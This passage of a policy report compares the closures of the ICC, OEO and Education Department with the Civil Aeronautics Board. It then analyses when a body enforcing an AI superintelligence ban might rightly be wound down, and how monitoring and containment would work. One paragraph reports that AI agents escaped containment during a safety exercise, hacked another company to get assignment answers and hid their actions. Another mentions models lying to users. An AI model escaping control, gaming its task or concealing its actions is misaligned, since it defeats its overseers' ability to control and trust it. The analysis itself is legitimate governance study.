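The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), which regulated railways and trucking, is the closest comparison with the CAB. It went through similar reforms under President Carter but lasted until the end of 1995, eleven years longer than the CAB.

### The Interstate Commerce Commission

Congress created the ICC in 1887, largely because farmers and small towns with only one railway had to pay whatever it charged. In 1935 Congress put trucking under the ICC too. By 1976 the ICC had more than 2,000 employees, about three times as many as the CAB.

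A law passed that year let the ICC exempt some rail traffic from regulation. Stone and Landry (2004) write in *Sunsetting the ICC* that the ICC ignored this power until Carter began appointing deregulators. The new commissioners allowed railways to sign contracts with individual customers and stopped regulating rail shipments of fresh fruit and vegetables. They also approved almost every application to start a trucking business, including some from applicants whose cheques for the processing fee bounced.

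Darius Gaskins, who had been Kahn's chief economist at the CAB, became chairman of the ICC in January 1980. According to Reason's *Regulation Retread* (1981), the ICC threatened to deregulate trucking completely if Congress did nothing, and this threat led Congress to pass the Motor Carrier Act of July 1980. The House passed it by 367 to 13 and the Senate by 70 to 20. A similar law for railways followed in October.

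Gaskins also cited Canada, saying that it had deregulated its railways in 1965 and that their productivity had risen significantly while that of American railways had barely grown. Later results supported him. The GW Regulatory Studies Center (2020) reports that average rail freight rates, adjusted for inflation, fell by 46 per cent between 1982 and 1996, and that studies attribute at least a third of the fall to deregulation.

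But Gaskins, who had worked at the CAB in the year that Congress gave it a closing date, did not ask Congress to close the ICC. In September 1980 he told The Christian Science Monitor that the ICC might shrink from about 2,000 employees to 1,800 by 1982, but would never go out of business (*ICC chairman sees railroads as next on the agenda for deregulation*, 1980).

He had a reason that Kahn lacked. An airline can move a plane to a route where fares are too high, but nobody is likely to build a second railway to a mine because the first one charges too much. Even many supporters of deregulation thought that customers who depend on a single railway, known as captive shippers, needed some protection.

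### What later chairmen wanted

Gaskins left early in 1981, soon after Ronald Reagan became president. Five of the people who chaired the ICC from 1980 on had very different views about its future.

| Chairman | Chosen by | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Darius Gaskins, from 1980 | Carter | Deregulate, but keep a smaller ICC |
| Reese Taylor, from 1981 | Reagan | Slow deregulation down |
| Heather Gradison, from 1985 | Reagan | Close the ICC and move its railway work elsewhere |
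| Gail McDonald, chairman in 1994 | Clinton | Keep the ICC |
| Linda Morgan, chairman in 1995 | Clinton | Carried out the closure |

Reagan had promised smaller government, so Taylor was an odd choice. He was a Nevada lawyer who had represented an association of trucking companies and had recently argued against letting new taxi companies enter the market freely. The Teamsters, the truck drivers' union, had supported Reagan's campaign and bitterly opposed deregulation. Reason cites reports that the union's lawyer first suggested Taylor and that the union's president gave Reagan a letter naming Taylor.

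Taylor fired the deregulators on his staff, but Reagan's other appointees often outvoted him. The commissioners disliked one another so much that by the summer of 1985 they had not held a regular meeting for a year. In 1982 Congress had cut the number of seats on the commission in a way that prevented Reagan from reappointing Taylor.

Gradison replaced him in December 1985. Within a few months the administration sent Congress a bill to abolish the ICC, and she supported it, provided that another body took over the remaining railway regulation. *Abolishing a Federal Agency* (Hogue 2024) lists the ICC's leaders among the opponents of abolition in this period, but Gradison was a clear exception. From 1986 both the president and the chairman wanted to close the ICC, but Congress still did not vote on the idea.

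Gradison resigned in tears in 1989. The Los Angeles Times' *Senators Said to Oppose Her* quotes her as saying that she and the White House had decided not to fight the Senate Commerce Committee. An unnamed ICC source told the paper that two Democratic senators, Ernest Hollings and James Exon, strongly opposed giving her another term.

Gradison's support for closing the ICC may have been part of the reason. At a meeting in 1986, lawyers who practised before the ICC had discussed opposing the reappointment of any commissioner who wanted to end it. Exon later complained about reformers who thought an agency was good enough to pay them but "not good enough to exist after they leave". But Gradison had also angered the railway unions, so this is not firm evidence that Congress punished her for wanting to close her agency.

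### How Congress closed it anyway

The chairmen of the committees responsible for the ICC protected it for years, so its opponents eventually tried to cut its budget instead. An amendment to a spending bill could eliminate the salaries of everyone who enforced the laws that the ICC was responsible for, though it could not repeal the laws themselves.

In 1993 the House rejected such an amendment by only 15 votes. Two commissioners had admitted that year that they were doing nothing to earn their pay, though one, Gregory Walden, promised to fight to keep his seat. McDonald defended the agency before Congress in the spring of 1994, but on 16 June the House voted 234 to 187 to remove all its funding, according to Voteview's *103rd Congress > House > Vote 844* (1994). The Senate agreed only to cut the budget by a third.

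President Clinton had opposed the House amendment. He changed his position after Republicans won control of Congress that November, and in January 1995 he said in his State of the Union address that the country did not need the ICC. The next House voted 417 to 8 to abolish it, as Voteview's *104th Congress > House > Vote 776* (1995) records. Clinton signed the law on 29 December, two days before the ICC's money ran out.

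Gradison wanted to close the ICC but could not. McDonald wanted to keep it, but Congress ended it less than two years after she testified. The chairman's opinion seems to have made little difference to whether the ICC survived.

### Why the ICC lasted longer than the CAB

The captive shippers explain less of the gap than they seem to. They were a reason to keep regulating some railway rates but not to keep the whole ICC, and in 1996 a much smaller board took over that regulation.

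Trucking companies also had more to lose than airlines. They agreed on prices through industry committees called rate bureaus. Rose suggests this helps explain why they made higher profits under regulation than airlines, since the CAB had effectively blocked such collusion. But the truckers lost their main fight in 1980, so their opposition cannot by itself explain why the ICC lasted fifteen more years.

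The most convincing explanation is that in 1980 Congress did not give the ICC a closing date like the one it had given the CAB. The ICC would continue unless Congress passed a law to end it, so a few committee chairmen could keep it open by doing nothing.

Before Congress could abolish the ICC, someone also had to sort out its many small duties. GAO examined some of them in 1987. Trucking companies had to send the ICC a 57-page report each year, and the Labor Department, the Army and several states used the figures. The ICC also enforced a law on who paid for damaged cargo. If Congress repealed that law without replacing it, older judge-made rules would come back into force, and they could be even stricter.

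Even the railways did not want Congress to repeal all the rules. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Disposition of Interstate Commerce Commission's Railroad Merger Rail Authority* (1995) records a hearing in February 1995 at which the head of Norfolk Southern spoke for most of the large railways. He asked Congress to repeal the great majority of the railway provisions but keep an independent board that could hear shippers' complaints and prevent states from imposing their own economic regulation.

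Congress created such a board, the Surface Transportation Board, which opened on 2 January 1996 inside the Transportation Department. It had the ICC's last three members, building and telephone numbers. Almost half of the ICC's employees went to the Federal Highway Administration instead. *Sunsetting the ICC* reports that Gus Owen, a member of the new board, had only his old ICC business card when asked for one that month, and that he said "Congress needed a trophy".

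GAO's *Interstate Commerce Commission* (1995) estimated that plans for reducing or eliminating the ICC would save between nothing and $39 million. In 2015 Congress made the ICC's successor, the Surface Transportation Board, an independent agency and increased its membership to five. The ICC's closure was still more than a change of name, because most economic regulation of trucking had ended. But its railway regulators survived as a separate body, unlike the CAB's regulators of domestic fares.

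### Howard Phillips and the Office of Economic Opportunity

Gaskins and Gradison both waited for Congress to decide the ICC's future, but Howard Phillips tried to close an agency before Congress had agreed.

The Office of Economic Opportunity (OEO) ran much of President Johnson's War on Poverty, including grants to local community action agencies. Congress had authorised its programmes until the middle of 1974. But in January 1973 President Nixon proposed a budget with no money for OEO in the coming year, and he made Phillips its acting director to dismantle it. Phillips was a conservative activist in his early thirties who had helped found Young Americans for Freedom. He objected on principle to much of the agency's work, especially its funding of local political organising.

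OEO had no equivalent of the comparison between PSA's fares and the CAB's. Studies of individual anti-poverty programmes had found mixed results, which could justify changing or ending some of them but did not show that the country no longer needed the agency's work.

When Phillips started to wind down the community action programme, the agency's employees and some of the organisations it funded sued him. On 11 April 1973 Judge William Jones of the federal district court in Washington ruled that a president's budget is a proposal, and that Phillips could not use it as authority to end a programme Congress had told the agency to run. In June, in a case brought by four senators, Jones ruled that Phillips held his job unlawfully because Nixon had never sent his nomination to the Senate. Phillips left the agency within weeks of that ruling.

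Nixon's next director, Alvin Arnett, ended up lobbying to save the agency, and Nixon forced him out in 1974. Early in 1975 a new body, the Community Services Administration, replaced OEO and continued the local grants. President Reagan brought in an experienced administrator, Dwight Ink, to run it. Congress abolished it in August 1981 and gave the states grants for similar work, and Ink closed it by the end of September. Phillips, who had no such law behind him, had been unable to close OEO.

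### Linda McMahon and the Department of Education

President Trump chose Linda McMahon as Secretary of Education for his second term and said he hoped she would put herself out of a job. Kahn used almost the same words about himself in 1978. But Kahn reached that view while running the CAB, whereas Trump had campaigned on closing the Education Department before he nominated McMahon.

Linda McMahon took office as education secretary in March 2025. Eight days later the department announced that layoffs and voluntary departures would reduce its staff from 4,133 to about 2,180. On 20 March Trump ordered her to take all steps the law permitted to "facilitate the closure" of the department. McMahon had told senators at her confirmation hearing that closing it completely would require Congress, which had created it by law in 1979.

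The order cited poor test scores as evidence that the department had failed. This is weaker than the evidence against the CAB, which set air fares itself. States and school districts run American schools, while the department mostly distributes money, enforces civil rights law and manages student loans. Low scores do not show whether another department would do those jobs better.

A group of states, school districts and unions sued. In May 2025 Myong Joun, a federal judge in Massachusetts, ordered the department to reinstate the employees it had laid off, reasoning that the department could not do the work Congress required without them. An appeals court refused to suspend his order, but the Supreme Court suspended it on 14 July, with three justices dissenting. The majority gave no reasons and did not decide whether the layoffs were legal. McMahon could therefore continue while the case went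 on, whereas Phillips had lost in court within three months.

She then began moving the department's work to other departments. In November 2025 it announced six agreements under which the departments of Labor, Interior, State, and Health and Human Services would help run many of its programmes. Labor received the largest share, including the main federal grants for schools with many poor children. These agreements move the daily work but leave the legal responsibility with the department, where Congress put it, so a later secretary could take the work back.

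In February 2026 Congress passed a spending law that kept the department's funding at roughly its previous level. The department still existed in law then, but it had about half of its former staff, and other departments were taking on many of its programmes.

### Persuaded leaders and preselected ones

Phillips and McMahon were each chosen to close their agency by a president who had already decided to close it, whereas Kahn changed his mind on the job. Leaders like Phillips and McMahon can be called "preselected", and leaders like Kahn "persuaded".

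The difference matters to anyone trying to judge from outside whether an agency is still needed. Suppose there is an even chance that an agency is useless, and that an open-minded official would call for closure in 60 per cent of cases where it was useless but only 10 per cent of cases where it was useful. A call for closure from that official would raise the probability that the agency is useless from 50 to about 86 per cent (0.6 ÷ 0.7). A preselected official would call for closure either way, so the probability would stay at 50 per cent. These figures are invented, but the reasoning does not depend on them. Phillips's opinion of OEO is therefore good evidence of Nixon's plans but very weak evidence of whether OEO was needed.

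Some leaders do not fit neatly into one category. Gaskins was a convinced deregulator when Carter promoted him, but he did not want to close the ICC. Gradison had served on the ICC for more than three years before she endorsed its abolition, so what she saw there may well have persuaded her. But her support is hard to interpret, because Reagan made her chairman shortly before his administration proposed abolishing the agency, and she had earlier worked for a railway.

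Kahn was persuaded that the board should close, and Robson only that it should be weaker. Cohen was closer to preselected, since he had told senators before they confirmed him that he was willing to end the board. His willingness helped carry out the policy but added little to the evidence that the policy was right. Kahn was the only chairman who came to support closure while in office and before Congress had settled the matter.

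Cohen was chosen for his views, as Phillips was, but Congress had already largely accepted the policy Cohen was appointed to carry out. Once Congress has decided to close an agency, it makes sense to appoint someone willing to close it. Nixon appointed Phillips to avoid waiting for Congress to make that decision.

Kahn's later opinions also suggest that he was not simply against regulators. In 1986 he argued that Congress should keep the ICC, if only to protect captive shippers. According to Stone and Landry, he also called the CAB's closure largely symbolic, a way to convince the public that the government was serious about deregulation. By then he thought the CAB would have managed the change better than the Transportation Department had.

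## Could a body that enforces an AI ban come to seek its own end?

Kahn turned against the CAB's powers partly because he came to see the daily work of regulating airlines as pointless. An official enforcing a ban on advanced AI might come to feel the same way. Whether anyone should trust that official's judgement depends on what the ban covers and what evidence it leaves for people to study.

No such body exists, so this section relies on proposals for one. The most detailed draft takes its precedents mainly from arms control treaties. The comparisons with the CAB are this report's own inferences from the board's history, unless attributed to a source.

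### What the proposals would ban

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present a complete treaty they drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence. They use "superintelligence" to mean AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

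MIRI's draft would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. That limit is slightly less than developers used for models near the frontier in 2025. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no permission. The draft would also restrict research that would make general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Owners of more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in monitored facilities.

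*A Narrow Path*, by the campaign group ControlAI, is a plan to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years. National laws would come first, then international institutions, then scientific work on powerful AI that people can control. A separate ControlAI brief, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, would turn national AI safety institutes into regulators that license training above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and ban certain abilities, such as escaping from a controlled environment, in models of any size. A training run of 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would be illegal under MIRI's draft but would not need a training licence under ControlAI's brief.

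The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence sets two conditions for lifting a ban but does not name anyone to enforce it. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives the full statement, which is one sentence long.

| Proposal | What it would ban | Who would enforce it | Who could lift the ban, and on what test |
|---|---|---|---|
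| MIRI's draft | Training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and research towards superintelligence | An international technical body under a US–China council, plus national agencies | The council, unanimously. Possible tests include years of success in making AI safe, agreement that the methods work, and controls on misuse |
| *A Narrow Path* and ControlAI's brief | Superintelligence and a list of dangerous abilities | National regulators, with international institutions later | A board could change the licensing thresholds. Neither the plan's summary nor the brief gives a test for ending the ban |
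| The October 2025 Statement | Developing superintelligence | Not named | Not named. The tests are broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support |

As of December 2026, the United States has no law against developing superintelligence and no agency to enforce one. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed both in a September bill, but it was unlikely to pass Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

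Sanders and Casar's bill would pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, but it would ban superintelligence permanently. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives no test for lifting the ban, so a later Congress would have to repeal it.

Under most of these plans, lifting the ban would not abolish the body that enforces it. MIRI's draft suggests that superintelligence might eventually come from a single project under global monitoring, which would still require a body to do the monitoring. ControlAI's regulator would still issue licences. Ending the ban would be closer to deregulation, and abolishing the body would take a separate decision.

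An official who asked to replace the ban with licences would therefore be making a different choice from Kahn's. Reviewing applications could take more staff than refusing them all. Albert Casey of American Airlines made a similar point about the 1977 airline bill.

### What could replace the evidence from California?

PSA could legally offer cheap flights alongside the airlines that the board controlled, so the two could be compared. A complete ban on an AI system rules out that kind of comparison, because nobody may build the system. Officials would have to judge it from weaker or narrower systems.

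The best substitute would be existing models. MIRI's draft would let people keep using models trained before the ban, including the 50 to 100 that had passed 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP by mid-2025. Researchers could use them to study alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably do what people intend. Years of good results would be some evidence, but only about systems roughly as capable as the ones tested. Scher and colleagues expect much harder alignment problems to appear only in more capable systems. The California evidence was limited in a similar but milder way, since PSA's short routes could not show what a flight to New York would cost.

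A ban could also block the research that might justify lifting it. Under MIRI's draft, training runs above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list, so anyone with a new way to train safer models would first need approval for it. The draft allows exceptions for safety evaluations, but the body would decide when to grant them. The CAB had similar control over its own evidence. When World Airways applied to offer a $79 cross-country fare, the CAB dismissed the application without a hearing, so it never tested the fare.

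The American bill might leave even less to study. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), it would also ban systems with warning signs such as the ability to deceive people. Some models in use in 2025 already lied to their users.

Most plans would keep narrow systems legal. Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* calls the more controllable kinds Tool AI and gives the example of AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go. If such tools discovered new medicines, people would see how much they could gain without superintelligence. That would strengthen the case for keeping the ban, whereas PSA's success strengthened the case against the board. Those discoveries would be very weak evidence of whether people could control a much more general system.

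A country outside the agreement would be the closest equivalent to California, but the body would exist largely to stop such a country from building superintelligence. MIRI's draft allows sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes against such a project.

Suppose a banned AI system got through anyway and no harm followed. Suppose also that people had thought such systems were equally likely to be fairly safe, with a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each, or dangerous, with a 20 per cent chance each. One harmless system would lower the probability of the dangerous case only from 50 to about 45 per cent. It would take 14 harmless systems in a row to bring it below 5 per cent. If the systems really were dangerous, the chance of getting through all 14 without a catastrophe would be about 4 per cent. These figures are invented, but they illustrate a real problem, which is that the most direct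 evidence would come from taking the risk the ban is meant to prevent.

The economists who studied airlines were right about what the board cost travellers but often wrong about what would happen after it closed. Knowing the cost was enough to justify closing the board, because failing to predict airline hubs put nobody's life at risk. An official deciding whether to lift an AI ban would need to know what would happen afterwards, because a wrong prediction could threaten people's survival.

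### Mistakes that cannot be undone

The board could have stopped approving the discount fares of 1977 if they had gone badly, but an AI developer may be unable to withdraw a model it has released. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can copy them. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could not stop people from using older models whose weights are already public.

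Developers can lose control of a system even without publishing it. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, and tried to hide what they were doing. A more capable system might do much more damage before anyone noticed.

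Kahn treated his inability to predict the airline industry as a reason to stop regulating it. That was reasonable when the worst likely results were bankruptcies and higher fares in some places. The same uncertainty is a reason to wait before lifting an AI ban if a mistake could kill everyone.

Some steps would still be fairly easy to reverse. Officials could raise the training limit slightly for a single monitored facility, keep the resulting model there, and shut it down if it behaved badly. How easily they could reverse this would depend on whether the model stayed contained.

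Keeping a ban also does irreversible harm. If advanced AI would have cured a disease, lifting the ban later would not help the people who had already died of it. And governments would gain new powers to track chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues admit that authoritarian governments could abuse these powers, though they think an uncontrolled race to superintelligence would be a bigger threat to freedom.

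### Who would benefit from closure?

Most of the trunk airlines fought to keep the CAB in 1975, so when its leaders supported closing it, nobody could easily accuse them of serving the industry. Many AI developers would want a ban lifted, because it would stop them from building what might become their most valuable products. If the leaders of an AI-ban body called for its abolition, they would be asking for what these companies wanted, and regulatory capture would be one obvious explanation.

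In the earlier comparison of persuaded and preselected officials, which used invented figures, an open-minded official's call for closure raised the probability that an agency was useless from 50 to 86 per cent. If there is also a one-in-three chance that the industry has captured the official, who would then call for closure whether or not the agency was useless, the call raises that probability to only about 65 per cent.

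But the AI industry might not agree about the ban. MIRI's draft would let companies keep selling access to models they had trained before the ban, but nobody could train a stronger competitor. The owners of the best old models would resemble the sixteen airlines that received certificates in 1938 for routes they already flew, so they might come to like the ban. New companies would have more reason to oppose it, and so would chip designers, whose research the draft also restricts. Some employees have other motives, and Cappelletti quotes people at OpenAI and Google DeepMind who supported the American bill.

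So capture could shorten a ban or prolong it. Critics of AI licensing mostly worry that a captured agency would protect established companies. *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*, published by the free-market think tank R Street Institute, argues that agencies that regulate a single industry are the most likely to be captured, because the agency and the industry both dislike disruption. R Street also doubts that one agency could have the expertise to judge AI in every field from policing to music. It does not cite the CAB, although the route moratorium would have been a good example of capture.

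In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), Tom Wheeler cites the Federal Communications Commission, which he once chaired. The agency issued more than three million licences to use the airwaves. Broadcasting licences were supposed to encourage competition and a variety of voices, but he says they gradually came to protect the companies that held them. He also recalls closing a pirate radio station that consisted of a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic, and he expects freely available models to make "pirate AI" just as easy.

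Wheeler still wants a new AI agency, but one that sets standards for everybody instead of licensing a few large companies. Another possible reply is that the licences in ControlAI's brief would depend on a developer's plans for reducing risk, including how to shut a system down, and not on whether the market needed another developer. The CAB did most of its damage by deciding whether the market needed another airline. Federal safety inspections of aircraft continued after Congress closed the board.

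The CAB's history is therefore a strong argument against limiting the number of AI companies and a much weaker one against safety checks. In practice the two could be hard to separate, since a safety test that only the richest companies could afford would also keep out their competitors. A complete ban avoids part of this problem because there are no licences to hand out, but each exception would bring it back.

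### Who would run it?

Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would jointly appoint a Director-General for four years, renewable once. At first they would probably choose someone who thought superintelligence was extremely dangerous, because governments that doubted the danger would be unlikely to sign. That person might resemble the zealots in Anthony Downs's theory of bureaucracy, who are devoted to a policy and not just to their jobs.

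If a leader like that came to favour lifting the ban, the change of mind would deserve attention. Someone who had signed the October 2025 Statement and later judged that its conditions had been met would be more convincing than someone who had always opposed it.

But such a leader could also be persuaded for a bad reason. Kahn lost patience with questions such as whether two affiliated companies could dress their staff in similar uniforms. MIRI's draft would create a division to answer questions about the boundaries of banned research. The draft would allow work on medical diagnosis but restrict work that made general models much more capable, and many projects might do both. The CAB faced absurd questions because its rules served little purpose, but an AI-ban body could face equally absurd ones while the danger was still real.

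Staff might also have a financial reason to favour lifting the ban. As soon as large training runs became legal, AI companies would want to hire people who knew how to assess them, so those people might earn more outside government. By contrast, William Niskanen assumed that officials lose pay and power when their agency closes.

The American bill would put the ban under a cabinet secretary, whom a president can normally dismiss at any time. Members of the CAB were harder to dismiss. A president who disliked the ban could appoint a secretary to dismantle it, as Trump appointed Linda McMahon to dismantle the Education Department. Roll Call reports that in September 2026 Trump repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI. If a secretary chosen to end the ban called it unnecessary, outsiders would learn very little about whether it was. The bill's expert advisory board could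 be a better guide, provided it published its advice and the secretary did not choose its members.

### One Congress or several governments

Congress could close the CAB without asking any other country. MIRI's draft would let its council lift the ban without a vote of all the member states, but the council would have to be unanimous. The council would start with only the United States and China, so either could block a change.

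Adding members would make this harder. Suppose each government has a 70 per cent chance of wanting to lift the ban and decides independently. The chance that all of them want to lift it would be 49 per cent with two governments and only 17 per cent with five. In reality governments influence one another, so the difference might be smaller. A larger council might make the ban seem fairer, but it would also make the ban last longer.

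MIRI's draft has no end date. It requires a conference every three years to review how the agreement is working, but the ban continues if the conference does nothing. In this respect the agreement is more like the ICC, which a few committee chairmen protected for years by not acting, than the CAB after 1978.

A dissatisfied government could leave the agreement with twelve months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large groups of AI chips, and other countries could still use force against it if it tried to build superintelligence. Staying in and refusing to cooperate would be easier. The council has to agree on the body's budget, and its members provide the money, so a single government could probably deprive the body of funds without voting to lift the ban. Congress used a similar method against the ICC.

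Support for a ban comes from both left and right, as support for airline deregulation did. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports that the October 2025 Statement had more than 50,000 signatories, including political figures from both sides and five Nobel laureates. Axios notes that Sanders and Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, both oppose data centres.

But some of these allies expect human extinction, while others worry more about unemployment or a few people gaining too much power. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might want to make progress on several of these problems before lifting a ban. Each condition added for lifting the ban would give another group a reason to keep it after the original danger had passed.

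### Three reasons to close

A body that enforces an AI ban might ask to be closed because its mandate was mistaken, because it had fulfilled its mandate, or because it no longer had the will to enforce the ban.

| Reason | What would have to be true | Evidence for it | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mandate was mistaken | The banned systems were never as dangerous as governments believed | Specific predictions of danger repeatedly fail, even for the strongest permitted systems | End the ban and most of the body |
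| The mandate is fulfilled | The systems were dangerous, but people have learned to build them safely | New methods pass demanding tests that officials chose in advance | Lift the ban in stages and keep safety checks |
| The will to enforce is gone | The danger remains, but officials are tired, captured or under political pressure | Inspections decline, violations go unpunished, or officials weaken the tests | Replace the leaders or restore the money, and keep the ban |

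Levine thought the CAB's mandate had been a mistake from the start. President Ford came closer to saying that the board had fulfilled its mandate, arguing that protection had suited an infant industry that had now matured. The difference mattered little in practice for airlines, because both arguments led to free entry, but it would matter a great deal for AI. If superintelligence had never been dangerous, developers would need little supervision after the ban. If it had been dangerous and people had learned to manage it, they would have to keep applying what they had learned.

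Officials who had lost the will to enforce a ban would probably not admit it, and would instead announce that they had fulfilled their mandate. The order of events could help outsiders judge whether that was true. The announcement would deserve little trust if inspections had been declining for years, or if officials had loosened the tests shortly before declaring that developers had passed them.

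Leaders might also sincerely conclude that they could no longer enforce the ban. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed to reach a given ability by a factor of three each year. If the restrictions on research did not slow this progress, a model that now takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train would take only 10<sup>22</sup> after a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without permission. The 16-chip limit on unmonitored computers would have to fall to one chip in about two and a half years to provide the same protection.

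ControlAI's founder warned in Persuasion in June 2026 that monitoring could become impossible within a few years for similar reasons. Closing a body that could no longer do its job might save money, but it would not mean the danger had passed.

### Too late or too early

The CAB is good evidence for the fear that an AI ban would last too long. The board went almost forty years without certifying a new trunk carrier, and the subsidy for small-town flights is still running almost forty years after it was supposed to end. A ban could also deprive people of a great deal without becoming unpopular, because patients would not miss treatments that nobody had invented, just as travellers did not miss cheap flights that had never existed.

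The opposite fear is just as reasonable, because each year without a disaster would make the inspections seem more wasteful, whether the ban had prevented one or there had never been any danger. Voters who strongly supported the ban at first might wonder after ten years what they were paying for.

Assume that superintelligence would be worth having once the risk was low enough. Keeping the ban for another year is then worthwhile if:

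fall in the probability of catastrophe × cost of a catastrophe > benefits lost in that year

Suppose the risk of catastrophe starts at 10 per cent and safety research removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year. Each year of delay forgoes 10 units of benefit. If a catastrophe would destroy 1,000 units, it is worth waiting four years, which lowers the risk to about 4 per cent. If it would destroy 10,000 units, it is worth waiting fourteen years, which lowers the risk to about 0.4 per cent.

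With these invented figures, two people could agree about every technical fact and still disagree by ten years about when to lift a ban. Scientists can estimate the risk, but they have no special authority to decide how much of it everyone else should accept. That is a good reason for the Statement's second condition, public support.

Public support for lifting the ban might take a long time to win. A comment on *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), plex's forum post about the Statement, cites a poll in which only 5 per cent of people favoured fast, unregulated AI development.

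The formula also shows why a ban would need safety research alongside it. If research stalled and the risk stayed at 10 per cent, another year of waiting would postpone the danger without reducing it. Governments would eventually have to choose between accepting that risk and giving up the technology altogether.

### Design choices that the CAB's record can test

Phased deregulation worked well for airlines. The CAB allowed price cuts before large price increases, and Congress deregulated cargo before passengers. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a proposal from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, sorts AI into levels of risk that could serve as phases. It would confine very risky work to a joint international laboratory and ban extremely risky work until adequate safety measures existed. An agency enforcing a ban could move systems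 down one level at a time, from prohibited to the joint laboratory and then to licensed companies.

Other plans include an expected end. Rodriguez and Cox describe *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China slow AI development under a verified deal and superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a decade of cautious work on alignment. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Larsen, one of the people behind the plan, says development should take perhaps a decade instead of a single year. An expected end date would give officials a target, but they could also use it as an excuse to declare success.

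Early phases would probably be the easiest, and success in them could make people overconfident. Air cargo was simpler than passenger service, and Congress learned little about hubs from the first cargo results. With AI, each phase should test something the next phase's safety depends on, such as whether containment holds against a system that tries to escape.

The end date in the 1978 Act probably did the most to close the CAB, because the board would close if Congress did nothing. Copying it for the core of an AI ban would be reckless, since superintelligence would become legal if the US and China deadlocked over renewing the ban. Governments could put end dates on the restrictions for less dangerous systems. For the core ban, they could instead set a date by which the body had to publish its evidence and each government had to vote in public.

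The 1978 Act also moved the burden of proof on new routes from the applicant to its opponents. An AI ban could make the same change one category at a time. Developers of medical models, for instance, might at first have to prove that each exception was safe. After several years without a serious accident, the body would have to prove danger to refuse one. The burden would stay on developers of the most capable systems. *Keep the Future Human* would let an agency raise its limit on computing only with something like provable safety guarantees.

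Otto (2025), in *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, describes a treaty that would put the burden of proof on those who favour a pause from the beginning. Countries would pause AI development only after AI safety institutes had found the risks unacceptable. This would make a needless ban less likely, but a pause might come too late if the institutes failed to recognise the risk.

Outside researchers would need access to the evidence. Economists could study PSA without the board's permission, and Congress had its own auditor check their work. Under MIRI's draft, the technical body would test models in monitored facilities, and its head could share detailed results with the public if this might reduce the chance of human extinction. Outsiders would then depend heavily on the body's own account of whether it was still needed. Independent teams, including some critics of the ban, could test models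 inside the same facilities under rules against taking dangerous methods out. Pulsifer's group at the CAB set a precedent by including Lucile Keyes, a longstanding critic of the board.

The body's remaining tasks would need a named successor. Less than a year before the CAB closed, federal agencies still disagreed about who would enforce its consumer rules. An AI-ban body would leave behind more sensitive work, including keeping a register of the world's AI chips and protecting the identities of people who had secretly reported violations. The choice of successor would matter too. The Transportation Department was lenient towards airline mergers after it took over their review from the CAB, and a ministry responsible for promoting the AI industry might be just as poor a choice to monitor it.

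Job security probably made the CAB's closure easier, because many employees could follow their work to other departments. The staff of an AI-ban body would need a similar guarantee so that they did not defend the ban just to keep their salaries, and governments could offer them another public job if it ended. Staff would also need a reason not to end the ban to get better-paid jobs, so governments could bar them for several years from working for the companies that would benefit.
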